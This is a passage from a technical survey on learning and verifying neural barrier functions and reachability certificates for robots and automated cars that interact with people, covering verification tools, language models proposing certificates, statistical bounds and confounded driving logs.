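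The discount makes the updates converge by shrinking the gap between different starting guesses. Without it, the minimum cannot increase the gap, but two guesses for V that differ by 5 m everywhere can stay 5 m apart forever. According to *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018), the undiscounted calculation therefore needs a particular starting guess to reach the correct answer. With the discount, each full round of updates multiplies the largest difference between guesses by at most the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, that difference at least halves every 69 rounds.

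Discounting biases the value most for distant dangers. Suppose the margin stays at 10 m until an unavoidable failure k steps later, when it drops to −5 m and stays there. The true value is −5 m, but the discounted value is 10 − 15γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, this is still positive four steps before the failure, so a car that updates ten times a second gets less than half a second's warning. At γ = 0.99, it gets about four seconds. Training therefore usually starts with a low γ and raises it gradually.

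*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by multiplying each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. The factor cannot turn a negative margin into a positive one, and the updates still provably converge. Over an unlimited horizon, however, the discounted margins of a permanently safe state shrink to zero, so every such state has the value zero and the value no longer measures how safe the state is.

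In practice, slow learning can matter more than the discount. Each one-step update spreads information about a failure back by only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used the worst margin over a random number of future steps, about 100 on average. They trained both versions on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and avoid moving obstacles. The one-step version rated 60.5% of the states that led to failure as safe, compared with 6.1% for the multi-step version. On the real robot, with people throwing balls at it, the rates rose to 72.2% and 30.5%.

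Reinforcement learning can handle far more state variables than grid methods can. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists seven methods that need no dynamics model, one of which handled 112 state variables. None of the seven trained against an adversary, so their learned values do not account for the worst action a human could take within a given bound.

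In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) trained a robot arm against an adversary in a simulation where the robot and a human arm reached for objects on a table. A network predicted the human's likely movements given the robot's plan, and the adversary chose the most dangerous action within the predicted range. Over 1,000 trials, the robot collided in 1.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% for a robot trained against every physically possible human action and 28.5% for one with no safety method. It finished in 1.9 seconds on average, while the robot trained against every possible action took 2.6. However, the prediction network had learned from simulated people programmed to avoid the type of object the robot was reaching for, so the collision rate is weak evidence of how safe the robot would be around people who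 react in other ways.

### Learning from safe demonstrations

Logged data often contain many hours of safe behaviour and few crashes. Robey, Hu and colleagues learn a barrier function from the safe data alone in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. They use the same three loss terms, with demonstrated states as safe samples. For unsafe samples, they take points from a thin layer around the demonstrated region, whether or not those points are dangerous, so the certified set stays within the region the experts visited. In the third term, the expert's recorded input shows that a suitable input exists, but computing dh/dt still requires known dynamics.

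Robey and colleagues also give conditions under which checking the samples is enough to guarantee that the certificate's inequality holds at the states between them. Let q = dh/dt + α(h) under the recorded input. If q is at least m at every sample, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the region lies within m/L of a sample, then q is nonnegative throughout the region. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Robey and colleagues verified the conditions for an example with two variables.

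Their larger example had two aircraft and six variables. In one version, each player flew both aircraft in a web-based game and kept them apart. The barrier function learned from these flights steered the aircraft clear of each other from every starting position tested. But because one person controlled both aircraft, the data contained no independent person reacting to the controller. Recorded traffic does include other drivers' reactions, but each recording shows only one reaction to one action, so it cannot show the worst reaction within an action bound.

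### Barriers for road users

Meng and colleagues used neural barrier functions to build the simulator itself. They gave each type of simulated road user its own barrier function, so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would react to an automated car instead of replaying recorded paths. They used five sets of recorded traffic from highways, roundabouts, a campus and intersections with pedestrians. A standard controller steered each road user towards a lane or destination, and a network trained jointly with the barrier function corrected the controller's output. For highways, they trained another network on recordings to predict when drivers change lanes.

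On four of the datasets, the method cut collision rates by 53.8% to 97.7% compared with the alternatives tested, which included imitation learning. It had no collisions in light highway traffic with 20 vehicles over five seconds. On one highway dataset, its simulated positions differed from the real trajectories by an average of 2.56 m, compared with 5.90 m for a calibrated car-following model that also had no collisions.

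Collisions still occurred in the harder settings. Meng and colleagues suggest noisy recordings and differences between training and test data as causes. Their labels may also be a cause, since they mark every state short of a collision as safe, even when a crash is already unavoidable.

They then simulated an automated car driving through a crowd. The car froze when the pedestrians followed recorded paths, but got through when the pedestrians used the learned barrier functions, because they stepped aside. Recorded pedestrians are unrealistic because they ignore the car, but pedestrians trained to avoid collisions may be too cooperative. A certificate trained with these cooperative pedestrians could depend on people getting out of the way, and the study leaves open whether real pedestrians always would.

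### Exploring to improve the human model

A robot can also improve its human response model by observing how people react to it. The most informative situations are often close encounters, which a safety filter is meant to prevent. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, measured this conflict in simulation. The simulated person moved towards a goal and away from the robot, and the robot had to learn how strongly the person reacted to it. One version of the robot sought situations where its predictions were uncertain, one avoided them and one headed for its own goal regardless. Each ran from 10 starting conditions for 100 time steps, with a filter that allowed for 99.7% of the predicted variation in human movement.

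The filter intervened an average of 19.7 times per run for the robot that sought uncertainty, 6.3 for the one that headed for its goal and 0.9 for the one that avoided uncertainty. The robot that sought uncertainty learned the model that performed best in new situations. The robot that avoided it soon predicted its own encounters accurately, but only because it had moved away from the person. Its model performed worst in new situations, so a low prediction error during operation can be misleading.

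The filter made the learned models worse, especially for the robot that sought uncertainty. When the simulated person reacted only at close range, the filter kept the robot away from most of the situations it needed to learn from. The filter made no significant difference when the person reacted from further away, because the robot could observe the reaction from a safe distance.

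## Verifying a trained certificate

Training produces a network that meets the barrier conditions at the sampled states. Verification has to establish the conditions at every state in the region, including the infinitely many that training never sampled. The usual approach is to look for a violation, which is a state with h ≥ 0 where either

- the state is unsafe, or
- for every permitted input, some human action within the action bound makes dh/dt + α(h) negative.

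If no such state exists, h is a control barrier function for the assumed dynamics. If the search finds one, an engineer can confirm the counterexample by substituting it into the formulas.

A verification method is sound if it never accepts an invalid certificate. It is complete if it accepts every valid one, given enough time and memory. Safety depends on soundness. An incomplete method may reject a valid certificate because the method is too imprecise, so the engineer cannot tell from a rejection whether to retrain the network or check it more finely.

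### Satisfiability solvers

The search for counterexamples during training often uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. The formula combines the network, the dynamics and the definition of a violation, so a result of "unsatisfiable" means that no violation exists.

How conclusive the solver's answer is depends on the functions in the formula. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that for piecewise-linear networks and polynomial dynamics, a solver such as Z3 is both sound and complete. Dynamics with sines or exponentials need a solver such as dReal, which works to a numerical tolerance δ. If dReal finds the formula unsatisfiable, the certificate is valid, but if it reports a possible violation, the certificate may be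 invalid or only within δ of being invalid.

The stopping-distance barrier from the car example is a valid certificate that dReal could not confirm. If the human brakes at exactly b_L and the automated car brakes fully, dh/dt is zero, so the condition holds on the boundary with no margin. dReal then reports a possible violation for any positive δ. A trained certificate avoids this if it satisfies the conditions by some margin, which is one reason to include the margin m in the training loss.

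The main drawback of solvers is their running time. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) ran dReal on four trained barrier functions. dReal verified two of them, each with two layers of 64 neurons, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, and timed out on the other two.

### Exact analysis of piecewise-linear networks

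Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network is a linear function, h = w·x + c. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. Since N neurons allow up to 2^N patterns, checking every region quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

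Ren and colleagues reduce the work by checking only the regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through, because a trajectory has to cross the boundary to leave the set. Within one region the gradient of h is the constant vector w, so the condition there is w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state. They prove that the set is forward invariant exactly when this holds in all such regions. The algorithm works as follows:

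1. Pick a state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halve the line between them until it locates a region on the boundary.
2. Move into each neighbouring region that the boundary also crosses, and continue until no new regions appear.
3. In each region, search for the lowest value of w·f(x) on the boundary. A negative value proves that the certificate is invalid.
4. If the search finds none and the dynamics are nonlinear, use dReal to prove that none exists.

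This also correctly handles the corners where regions meet and h has no gradient. Some earlier methods assigned a gradient there by convention, which Ren and colleagues criticise as not rigorous.

The method was tested on 24 trained networks for systems with two to six state variables. It verified 17 and proved the other seven invalid, so completing training does not guarantee a valid certificate. An earlier exact method verified only five of the 24. Extra variables make verification slower. A network with two layers of 96 neurons took 5.5 hours on a three-variable system, and a network with just 20 neurons took the same time on a six-variable one.

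### Lipschitz bounds on a grid

A simpler method uses a regular grid with the same argument that Robey and colleagues used for demonstrated states. The margin at the grid points must exceed any change between them, and the Lipschitz constant L limits that change per unit of distance.

The method is sound if L is a true upper bound, but not if the engineer estimates L from samples and misses a steep spot. It is also incomplete, because a valid certificate with no margin fails the check on every grid, however fine.

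The grid check also needs many points. Suppose a network for the car example has a margin of 0.5 and an L of 6. Covering gaps up to 100 m and both speeds up to 30 m/s takes about 100 million points. A second car ahead adds another gap and speed, which raises the number to about 10^14.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies a method of this type to the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting populations. The method finished in 86 seconds with two variables, using a million samples, but with three it needed 64 million samples and had not finished after 12 hours.

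### Linear bound propagation

A grid wastes effort where the conditions hold easily. Linear bound propagation instead computes guaranteed limits on h and dh/dt over a whole cell of states at once, and divides the cell only if those limits are too loose to settle the question. Vertovec and colleagues apply it to control barrier functions in these steps:

1. Divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three.
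2. Enclose each neuron's output between two linear functions. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, for example, its output lies between 0 and 0.75(z + 1). Combining these bounds layer by layer gives linear bounds on h.
3. Bound the gradient of h in the same way, using the chain rule.
4. Replace the dynamics by a linear approximation plus a guaranteed limit on its error.
5. Combine everything into linear bounds on dh/dt + α(h). A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.
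6. If the lower bound is non-negative throughout the cell, the cell passes. If the upper bound is negative at a state where h ≥ 0, that state is a counterexample. Otherwise, split the cell along its longest edge and repeat.

The gradient and the dynamics are both uncertain within a cell, and dh/dt is their product. If two factors p and r are at least p₀ and r₀, then (p − p₀)(r − r₀) ≥ 0, so pr ≥ p₀r + r₀p − p₀r₀. The right-hand side is linear in p and r, so the bounds stay linear.

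Linear bounds are much tighter than separate ranges for each term. Take the one-weight network from the training example, with w = 0.09, both cars braking fully and both speeds between 10 and 20 m/s. Then

dh/dt = v_L − v + 1.08v − v_L.

Bounding each term separately gives a minimum of 10 − 20 + 10.8 − 20 = −19.2, which is too low to prove that the sum is positive. Near 10 m/s, this method works only if the range is split into cells no wider than 0.4 m/s. Linear bounds keep each term as a function of v, so the terms cancel to 0.08v, which is at least 0.8 over the whole range. In a real network the cancellation is only approximate, but it still greatly reduces the number of cells needed.

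The repeated splitting is a form of branch-and-bound, a search strategy that divides a problem until each part is easy to decide. The cells are independent, so a graphics processor can check thousands in parallel. Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their networks on a consumer graphics card. Verification took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds for the two networks that had taken dReal 635 and 1,820 seconds. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out, took 145 seconds. The slowest case, apparently a cart balancing a pole, had four state variables and needed about three million cells and 36 minutes.

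The method is sound, but like dReal, it can keep splitting without reaching a decision when a certificate has no margin. The best-known general tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to tighten them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using it for control systems. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) combines it with a solver, using dReal to check a quadratic Lyapunov function and α,β-CROWN to check a neural one.

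### Training with a loss that proves the result

Bounds over whole cells are fast to compute, so the training loss can use them directly. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampled states in the loss with sets of states. In the terms used here, the loss penalises the highest value h could take in the unsafe set, the lowest value h could take among the starting states and the lowest value dh/dt could take on the boundary. Because the bounds are guaranteed, a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid, and no separate check is necessary.

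The tests covered 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with ten training runs on each from different random weights. Every run produced a valid certificate, and the average time per system ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. On an eight-variable linear system, the method took 1.0 second. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and solver checks, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with an exponential term, where it took 0.1 seconds and the method took 19.

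The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network for each system. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and the number of splits on three of the systems, some combinations never succeeded. The networks also had only about ten neurons, and the systems had no control input.

### Verifying a controller step by step

Reachability analysis checks a neural controller without using a barrier function. It starts from a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every possible next state plus a small excess, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe for that many steps. The excess accumulates, however, and the sets can grow too large to be useful.

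To limit this growth, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, represent the controller and the dynamics over all the steps as a single computation and apply branch-and-bound to it. The algorithm can split the range of a neuron or a state variable at any step, and it tracks how later states depend on earlier ones. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. The safety claim was true in eight of them, and the method certified six of those. The largest problems it certified had six state variables. One of these, an adaptive cruise controller, took 0.5 seconds for 50 steps, compared with 60 seconds for CORA, the strongest competing tool.

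The method failed on a 12-variable quadrotor and a four-variable spacecraft docking problem, so the number of variables alone does not determine the difficulty. It computed the possible states of a 12-variable airplane, but the safety claim for that system was false. Even a successful result covers only the chosen number of steps, whereas a barrier function covers all later time.

### The largest verified systems

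The methods described so far handle only up to about ten state variables. Alavi and colleagues verified systems with thousands by using monotone dynamics, in which larger values of the state and input never lead to smaller state values at the next step. They also assume that increasing any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Under these two assumptions, they prove that a system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists.

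In each cell, the state with the highest value of every variable is the worst, so if it stays safe, all the others do too. This greatly reduces the number of checks. With a fixed number of cells, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

The car-following example has this property when the automated car brakes fully. The states are ordered by danger, which increases with a smaller gap, a faster automated car or a slower car ahead. A more dangerous state always leads to a more dangerous next state, and harder braking by the human makes the next state more dangerous. For gaps of 40 to 45 m, an automated car at 15 to 20 m/s and a car ahead at 20 to 25 m/s, the only case to check is a 40 m gap with both cars at 20 m/s and the human braking as hard as the bound allows.

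Alavi and colleagues certified a model of a freeway with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds. The certificate proves that traffic density stays below a limit on every section for all permitted inputs. Certifying their largest system, a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators based on the layout of a European power grid, took 787 seconds and 13,666 samples. The competing methods ran out of memory or had not finished after 12 hours.

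| Study | System | State variables | Network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Cart balancing a pole | 4 | Two layers of 64 neurons | 36 minutes |
| Ren and colleagues | Nonlinear test system | 6 | 20 neurons | 5.5 hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Adaptive cruise control, 50 steps | 6 | Neural controller, no barrier | 0.5 seconds |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Nonlinear test system | 9 | About 10 neurons | 1.1 seconds |
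| Alavi and colleagues | Coupled oscillators | 13,659 | Monotone network | 13 minutes |

The times come from different computers and different problems, so they indicate only what is feasible.

Human reactions often break monotonicity. A driver behind the automated car normally slows down as the gap closes, so a more dangerous gap leads to a safer speed, and no single corner of the cell is the worst case. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which separates the influences that push a variable up from those that push it down. But the larger system can include combinations that never occur in the original, so a safe system may fail the check.

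### Language models that propose barrier functions

A sound verifier works for a certificate from any source, so engineers can also ask a language model for a formula. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 100 systems with one to eight state variables each, and 68 of the systems also need a controller. The program retrieves a similar solved problem, and the language model then proposes a barrier function. The program tests the function on 5,000 sampled states and, if it passes, sends it to an SMT solver. When a check fails, the program gives the model the violated condition and a counterexample, and the model tries again.

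With a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. The full procedure raised these numbers to 90 and 46. Forty-nine of the 90 needed only one attempt. Newer models would probably do better.

Many of the answers are simple enough to check by hand. One four-variable system settles at a target state, with x₁ = 4.5 and x₂ = 1.5. Writing e₁ and e₂ for the distances of x₁ and x₂ from these values, and reversing the sign to match the convention used here, the proposed function is

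h = 25 − e₁² − e₂² − x₃² − x₄².

Substituting the dynamics gives dh/dt = e₁² + e₂² + (e₁ − e₂)² + x₃² + 0.6x₄². This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and the system cannot leave the set. A formula like this is easier to verify than a network with thousands of weights.

The ten unsolved problems involved complicated dynamics, often mixing trigonometric and exponential terms. For some, the model never found a valid function, and for others, the solver could not finish the check. A better language model helps only with finding the function.

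### Why people make verification harder

Dividing each state variable into ten ranges gives 10^4 cells for four variables and 10^10 for ten. Vertovec and colleagues' slowest run checked about 1,400 cells per second, and checking 10^10 cells at that rate would take 82 days. Their four-variable system needed a finer division, equivalent to about 42 ranges per variable. A faster computer helps, but each variable added at ten ranges multiplies the work by ten.

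A human model can add many variables to the state. Suppose a learned predictor estimates a pedestrian's next position from the last ten. A barrier condition has to hold for every state, so the state has to include everything that affects the future. The ten positions, with two coordinates each, add 20 variables.

The predictor also adds a second network to the loop. In the car example, dh/dt contains the term −(∂h/∂v_L)a. If a network predicts the braking a, both factors come from networks, and the verifier can only bound each one separately. If ∂h/∂v_L lies between 1 and 1.5 within some cell and the predicted braking lies between 4 and 8 m/s², the verifier can only place the product between 4 and 12, even if the largest values never occur together. It has to split the cell to tighten this range. Vertovec and colleagues note that their method can bound dynamics that are themselves neural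 networks, so the obstacle is the amount of computation.

An action bound is far easier to verify than a learned predictor. Because dh/dt is linear in a, its lowest value occurs at one end of the permitted range, so the verifier needs to check only two values of a in each cell. It needs no second network or record of past behaviour. This is a practical reason to prefer a bound, even when a learned predictor would be more accurate.

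None of the verified certificates described above includes a learned model of human behaviour. The closest work on driving is *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), which uses a theorem prover to show that a neural controller drives safely among other cars on a straight highway. The proof holds for unlimited time and leaves quantities such as speeds and braking limits as symbols, so it applies to many vehicles. But the other cars follow equations that the engineers wrote.

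Verifying only the states the system is about to enter reduces the number of cells to check. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts the next region and checks the certificate there while the system runs. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computation. However, the monitor finds a flaw in the certificate only shortly before the system reaches it, so the system needs a fallback policy that still works from there. When people are nearby, the predicted region also depends on what they are about to do.

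### Statistical checks

When engineers cannot obtain a proof, they can run the controller from many random starting states and count the failures. Wang and colleagues describe methods of this type, which treat the certificate and the controller as a black box. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

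The number of runs does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, so this approach works for systems that no solver can handle. However, the result applies only to a typical starting state drawn from the chosen distribution. If one starting state in a million leads to failure, 3,000 runs have only a 0.3% chance of including one. A formal method either finds such states or proves that there are none.

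The distinction matters most when something pushes the system towards the few states where the certificate is wrong. An optimised controller may keep returning to those states if the certificate allows a faster route there, and a hostile person may look for them. Randomly chosen starting states then no longer represent the states reached in use. Certificates built from recordings need the same caution. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains neural certificates on past trajectories of a system, so its evidence applies to new trajectories from the same source.

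### What verification leaves open

Verification can show that the network fits the assumed dynamics, but it provides no evidence that those dynamics, including the human response model, are right. In the earlier example, the designer assumed braking of at most 6 m/s², and the driver ahead braked at 8 m/s². An exact method would have verified that certificate. A larger network, a finer grid or a better solver would not have prevented the collision, because each would have used the same 6 m/s² limit.

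## Allowing for errors in the model of people

Every prediction of human behaviour contains some error. If an engineer can put an upper limit on that error, the certificate can allow for it in advance. Finding a limit that holds for people is hard because logs of human behaviour are finite and often biased. These errors exist before anyone reacts to the controller. People may also change their behaviour because of it, which is a separate problem.

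### A margin for bounded error

Suppose the real dynamics are dx/dt = f(x, u) + d. The model supplies f, and the engineer knows only that the size of the error d never exceeds a bound ρ. Then

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x, u) + ∇h·d,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. The error does most harm when it points directly against the gradient. It then lowers dh/dt by ‖∇h‖ρ, the length of the gradient times the error bound. The real system therefore meets the barrier condition if the model meets a stricter one:

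∇h·f(x, u) − ‖∇h‖ρ ≥ −α(h).

*Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty* (Alan, Molnar and colleagues, 2023) compares this margin with ten others. Some alternatives estimate the error while the system runs, correct the model and add a margin only for the error that remains. The bound can also vary with state and time, as in *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025).

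In the car-following example, suppose the model predicts that the human brakes at â, with an error of at most ρ. This error affects h only through the human's speed, and the sensitivity of h to that speed is v_L/b_L. At 20 m/s with b_L = 8 m/s², the sensitivity is 2.5, so the margin is 2.5ρ. The general formula gives 4.3ρ because it uses the full gradient, which also includes the gap and the automated car's own speed, and the error does not affect either of these.

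A prediction of a person's behavior is useful only if its error bound is tighter than the person's physical limits. For example, if both cars are traveling at 20 m/s, with h = 10 m, b = 6 m/s² and α(h) = h, and the model predicts gentle braking of 2 m/s², then without a margin the filter allows the automated car to accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². With a margin of ρ = 2 m/s², it allows no acceleration. With ρ = 6 m/s², the margin covers all braking up to b_L, and the automated car must brake at 3 m/s², the same as with no prediction.

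Alan and colleagues also bound how far the system can leave the certified set if the engineer sets ρ too low. With α(h) = γh, it stays in a larger set where h is at least −GΔ/γ, as long as the filter can still find a permitted input there. Here Δ is the amount by which ρ is too low, and G is the greatest length of the gradient on the edge of the larger set. In the car example, again using only the sensitivity to the human's speed, an underestimate of 1 m/s² lets h fall to −2.5 m. This 2.5 m shortfall exceeds the 2 m margin d0, so the certificate no longer rules out a collision. Alan and colleagues also simulated a controller that had to keep a pendulum upright while an unknown force pushed it. With ρ at half its true value, the pendulum left the safe set. With ρ at twice its true value, the pendulum stayed inside but moved within a smaller part of the set.

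For people, ρ can come from physical limits, from a regulation or from data. Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, learned it from the observed motion of others using Gaussian processes, which predict a value together with its uncertainty. Their simulated robot had to cross a space with 3 to 12 moving agents, about half of which ignored everyone else. It collided in 1.5% of 1,000 trials, compared with 15.0% for a filter without the learned margin. They acknowledge that the method assumes normally distributed errors, a strong assumption for agents who might do one of several distinct things. For instance, if a pedestrian is equally likely to pass on the left or the right, the average prediction is a path straight into the robot.

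### When the logs omit what drivers saw

Logs give a misleading bound if the people in them acted on something that the sensors did not record. Take an invented example. At a crossing, 20% of pedestrians are distracted. If a car keeps its speed, the collision risk is 0.1% with an attentive pedestrian and 5% with a distracted one. Human drivers notice distraction and always slow down for it, but the logs do not include it. The records of cars that kept their speed therefore contain only attentive pedestrians, and the collision rate in them is 0.1%. A controller that cannot see distraction will meet both kinds of pedestrian. If it keeps its speed, its risk is

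0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

almost eleven times the logged rate. More logs from the same drivers would only confirm the 0.1%.

Risks estimated from the logs can even put the actions in the wrong order. Suppose that slowing down cuts the risk to 0.01% with attentive pedestrians and 0.5% with distracted ones, and that drivers slow down only for the distracted. The logged risk is 0.5% for slowing down and 0.1% for keeping speed. The controller's risk is 0.108% if it slows down, which is a tenth of its risk if it keeps speed.

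Statisticians call a hidden variable of this kind an unmeasured confounder, because it affects both the recorded action and its outcome. Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, give the general formulas. Let w be the hidden variable and P(w | x) its distribution when the visible state is x. Let π_b(u | x, w) be the probability that the logged driver chooses action u, and P(x′ | x, u, w) the probability that the next state is x′. The logs follow

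P_log(x′ | x, u) = Σ_w P(w | x) π_b(u | x, w) P(x′ | x, u, w) / Σ_w P(w | x) π_b(u | x, w),

while a controller that cannot see w faces

P_deployed(x′ | x, u) = Σ_w P(w | x) P(x′ | x, u, w).

The first formula weights each value of w by how often drivers chose u when they saw it. At the crossing, distracted pedestrians get zero weight in the records for keeping speed. If drivers overlooked distraction one time in ten and kept their speed for everyone else, the logged risk would rise to 0.22%, still a fifth of the true risk. In a small example by Jing and Nakahira, the probability that an action is safe is 1 when estimated from the logs but 0.55 in deployment.

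### A certificate for probabilities

Nobody can compute dh/dt reliably when it depends on a hidden variable. Jing and Nakahira therefore apply the idea of invariance to a probability instead of a state. Let Ψ(x, t) be the probability of staying safe from time t to the end of the episode if the controller follows a fixed reference policy π. The calculation uses the deployed statistics. The certificate permits an action u only if

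E[Ψ(x′, t + 1) | x, u] ≥ Ψ(x, t),

where E is the average over the possible next states. Under this rule the average of Ψ never falls, so if Ψ starts above 1 − ε, its average stays above 1 − ε. Count Ψ as zero from the moment a run fails. At the end of the episode Ψ is then 1 for every run that stayed safe and 0 for every other run, so the probability of a safe run is at least 1 − ε.

To check the rule, the controller uses Q(x, t, u), the probability of staying safe if it takes u now and follows π afterwards. The condition becomes

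Q(x, t, u) ≥ the average of Q(x, t, u′) over the actions u′ that π might take.

Some action always meets this condition, because the largest of several numbers is at least their average. With a control barrier function, such an action is not automatically available. But the guarantee depends on the reference policy π. If π is safe only 90% of the time from the starting state, the certificate cannot guarantee more than 90%.

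At the crossing, suppose π keeps speed half the time and slows down half the time. With the deployed risks, Q is 98.92% for keeping speed and 99.89% for slowing down. The average is 99.41%, so only slowing down passes. With the logged risks, Q is 99.9% for keeping speed and 99.5% for slowing down, so only keeping speed passes. An engineer who calculated Q from the raw logs would get a certificate that forbids slowing down, which is the safer action.

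Better statistics alone will not correct Q. According to *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), logs that are missing a confounder are generally not enough to determine an action's effect without further causal assumptions or extra information. Jing and Nakahira give the example of assuming that the logs include a mediator, a variable through which the action has its whole effect on the next state, and that the hidden variable influences the mediator only through the action. Their method estimates how each action changes the mediator and how the mediator changes the next state, then combines the two estimates.

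The logs must also contain enough variation. If drivers always slow down for distracted pedestrians and their cars always respond as intended, the logs contain no examples of a car keeping its speed near a distracted pedestrian, so no formula can recover the 5% from them.

Another assumption is that once the visible state is known, the past provides no further information about the hidden variable. This fits people badly, since a pedestrian who is looking at a phone now will probably still be looking at it a second later. Recording a cue such as the direction of the pedestrian's head would make part of the hidden variable visible. A further assumption is that the pedestrians treat the automated car as they treated the human drivers.

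Jing and Nakahira tested the certificate on a simulated car that had to obey a changing speed limit for ten steps, with a required safety probability of 80%. The hidden variable was the slipperiness of the road, which the logged drivers could see and the controller could not. The certificate met the requirement, but a barrier-function method that relied on the logged statistics did not. The simulation supplied the certificate with an unbiased Q, so the test shows that the certificate works once the bias has been corrected, but it does not test the correction itself. It also did not involve any people.

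### How much data rare events need

Unbiased logs are still finite. As in the statistical checks of a certificate, n independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on the failure probability p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The approximation uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate for small p. A bound of 10^-8 requires 300 million trials without a failure under this rule.

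Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that safety-critical robots need to guarantee a failure probability near 10^-8. The methods they reviewed used 0.001 or more. For a car that plans ten seconds ahead, a failure probability of 0.001 per plan means about one safety violation every three hours, while 10^-8 means about one every 32 years of continuous driving. They estimate that the failure probability for human drivers is below 10^-7.

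A large fleet can collect 300 million ten-second trials, which at 100 km/h amount to about 83 million km of driving. But the resulting bound holds only on average over the situations the fleet met, whereas a certificate needs a bound on human behaviour that holds in each kind of situation. Most of the driving provides no data on any one kind.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick tested learned bounds on highD, a set of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. They made the task as easy as they could. Each test trajectory closely matched examples in the training data, with similar surroundings and positions within two feet of each other over the first two seconds. They also gave the models the lane each driver was heading for, and a prediction had to hold for only two seconds.

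Normal distributions described the drivers reasonably well down to failure probabilities of about 1%. For rarer events, the predicted probabilities were often wrong by several orders of magnitude, and combining up to four normal distributions did not help. Because drivers occasionally swerve, the bound for a failure probability of roughly 10^-7 also extended into the neighbouring lanes. A car that respected this bound could hardly drive alongside another car.

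Quantile regression, which estimates the bound directly without assuming a distribution, needed too much data. The lowest failure probability it could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend held, reaching 10^-8 would require trillions of kilometres of driving data. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. Another method that assumes no distribution reached only about 10^-4 with 40,000 closely matching trajectories, in line with the 3/n rule.

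The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and uses data from one country's highways, so the figure in kilometres is rough. The trend is more certain, because learning theory gives a lower bound on the required data that grows in the same way. The step from the whole system to the human model is weaker, because a person can exceed the predicted bound without causing a collision. For example, the driver ahead might brake at 10 m/s² when the automated car has an extra 5 m of margin. The human model may therefore fail more often than 10^-8 if the rest of the system can prevent most of its failures from causing collisions.

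### Conformal prediction

At more modest confidence levels, conformal prediction gives an error bound without assuming a particular distribution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic method:

1. Collect K prediction errors from cases that the predictor did not train on. These are the calibration data.
2. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ.
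3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the bound C.

A new error then exceeds C with probability at most δ. With 99 recorded errors in predicted braking and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. The engineer can use C as ρ in the tightened barrier condition.

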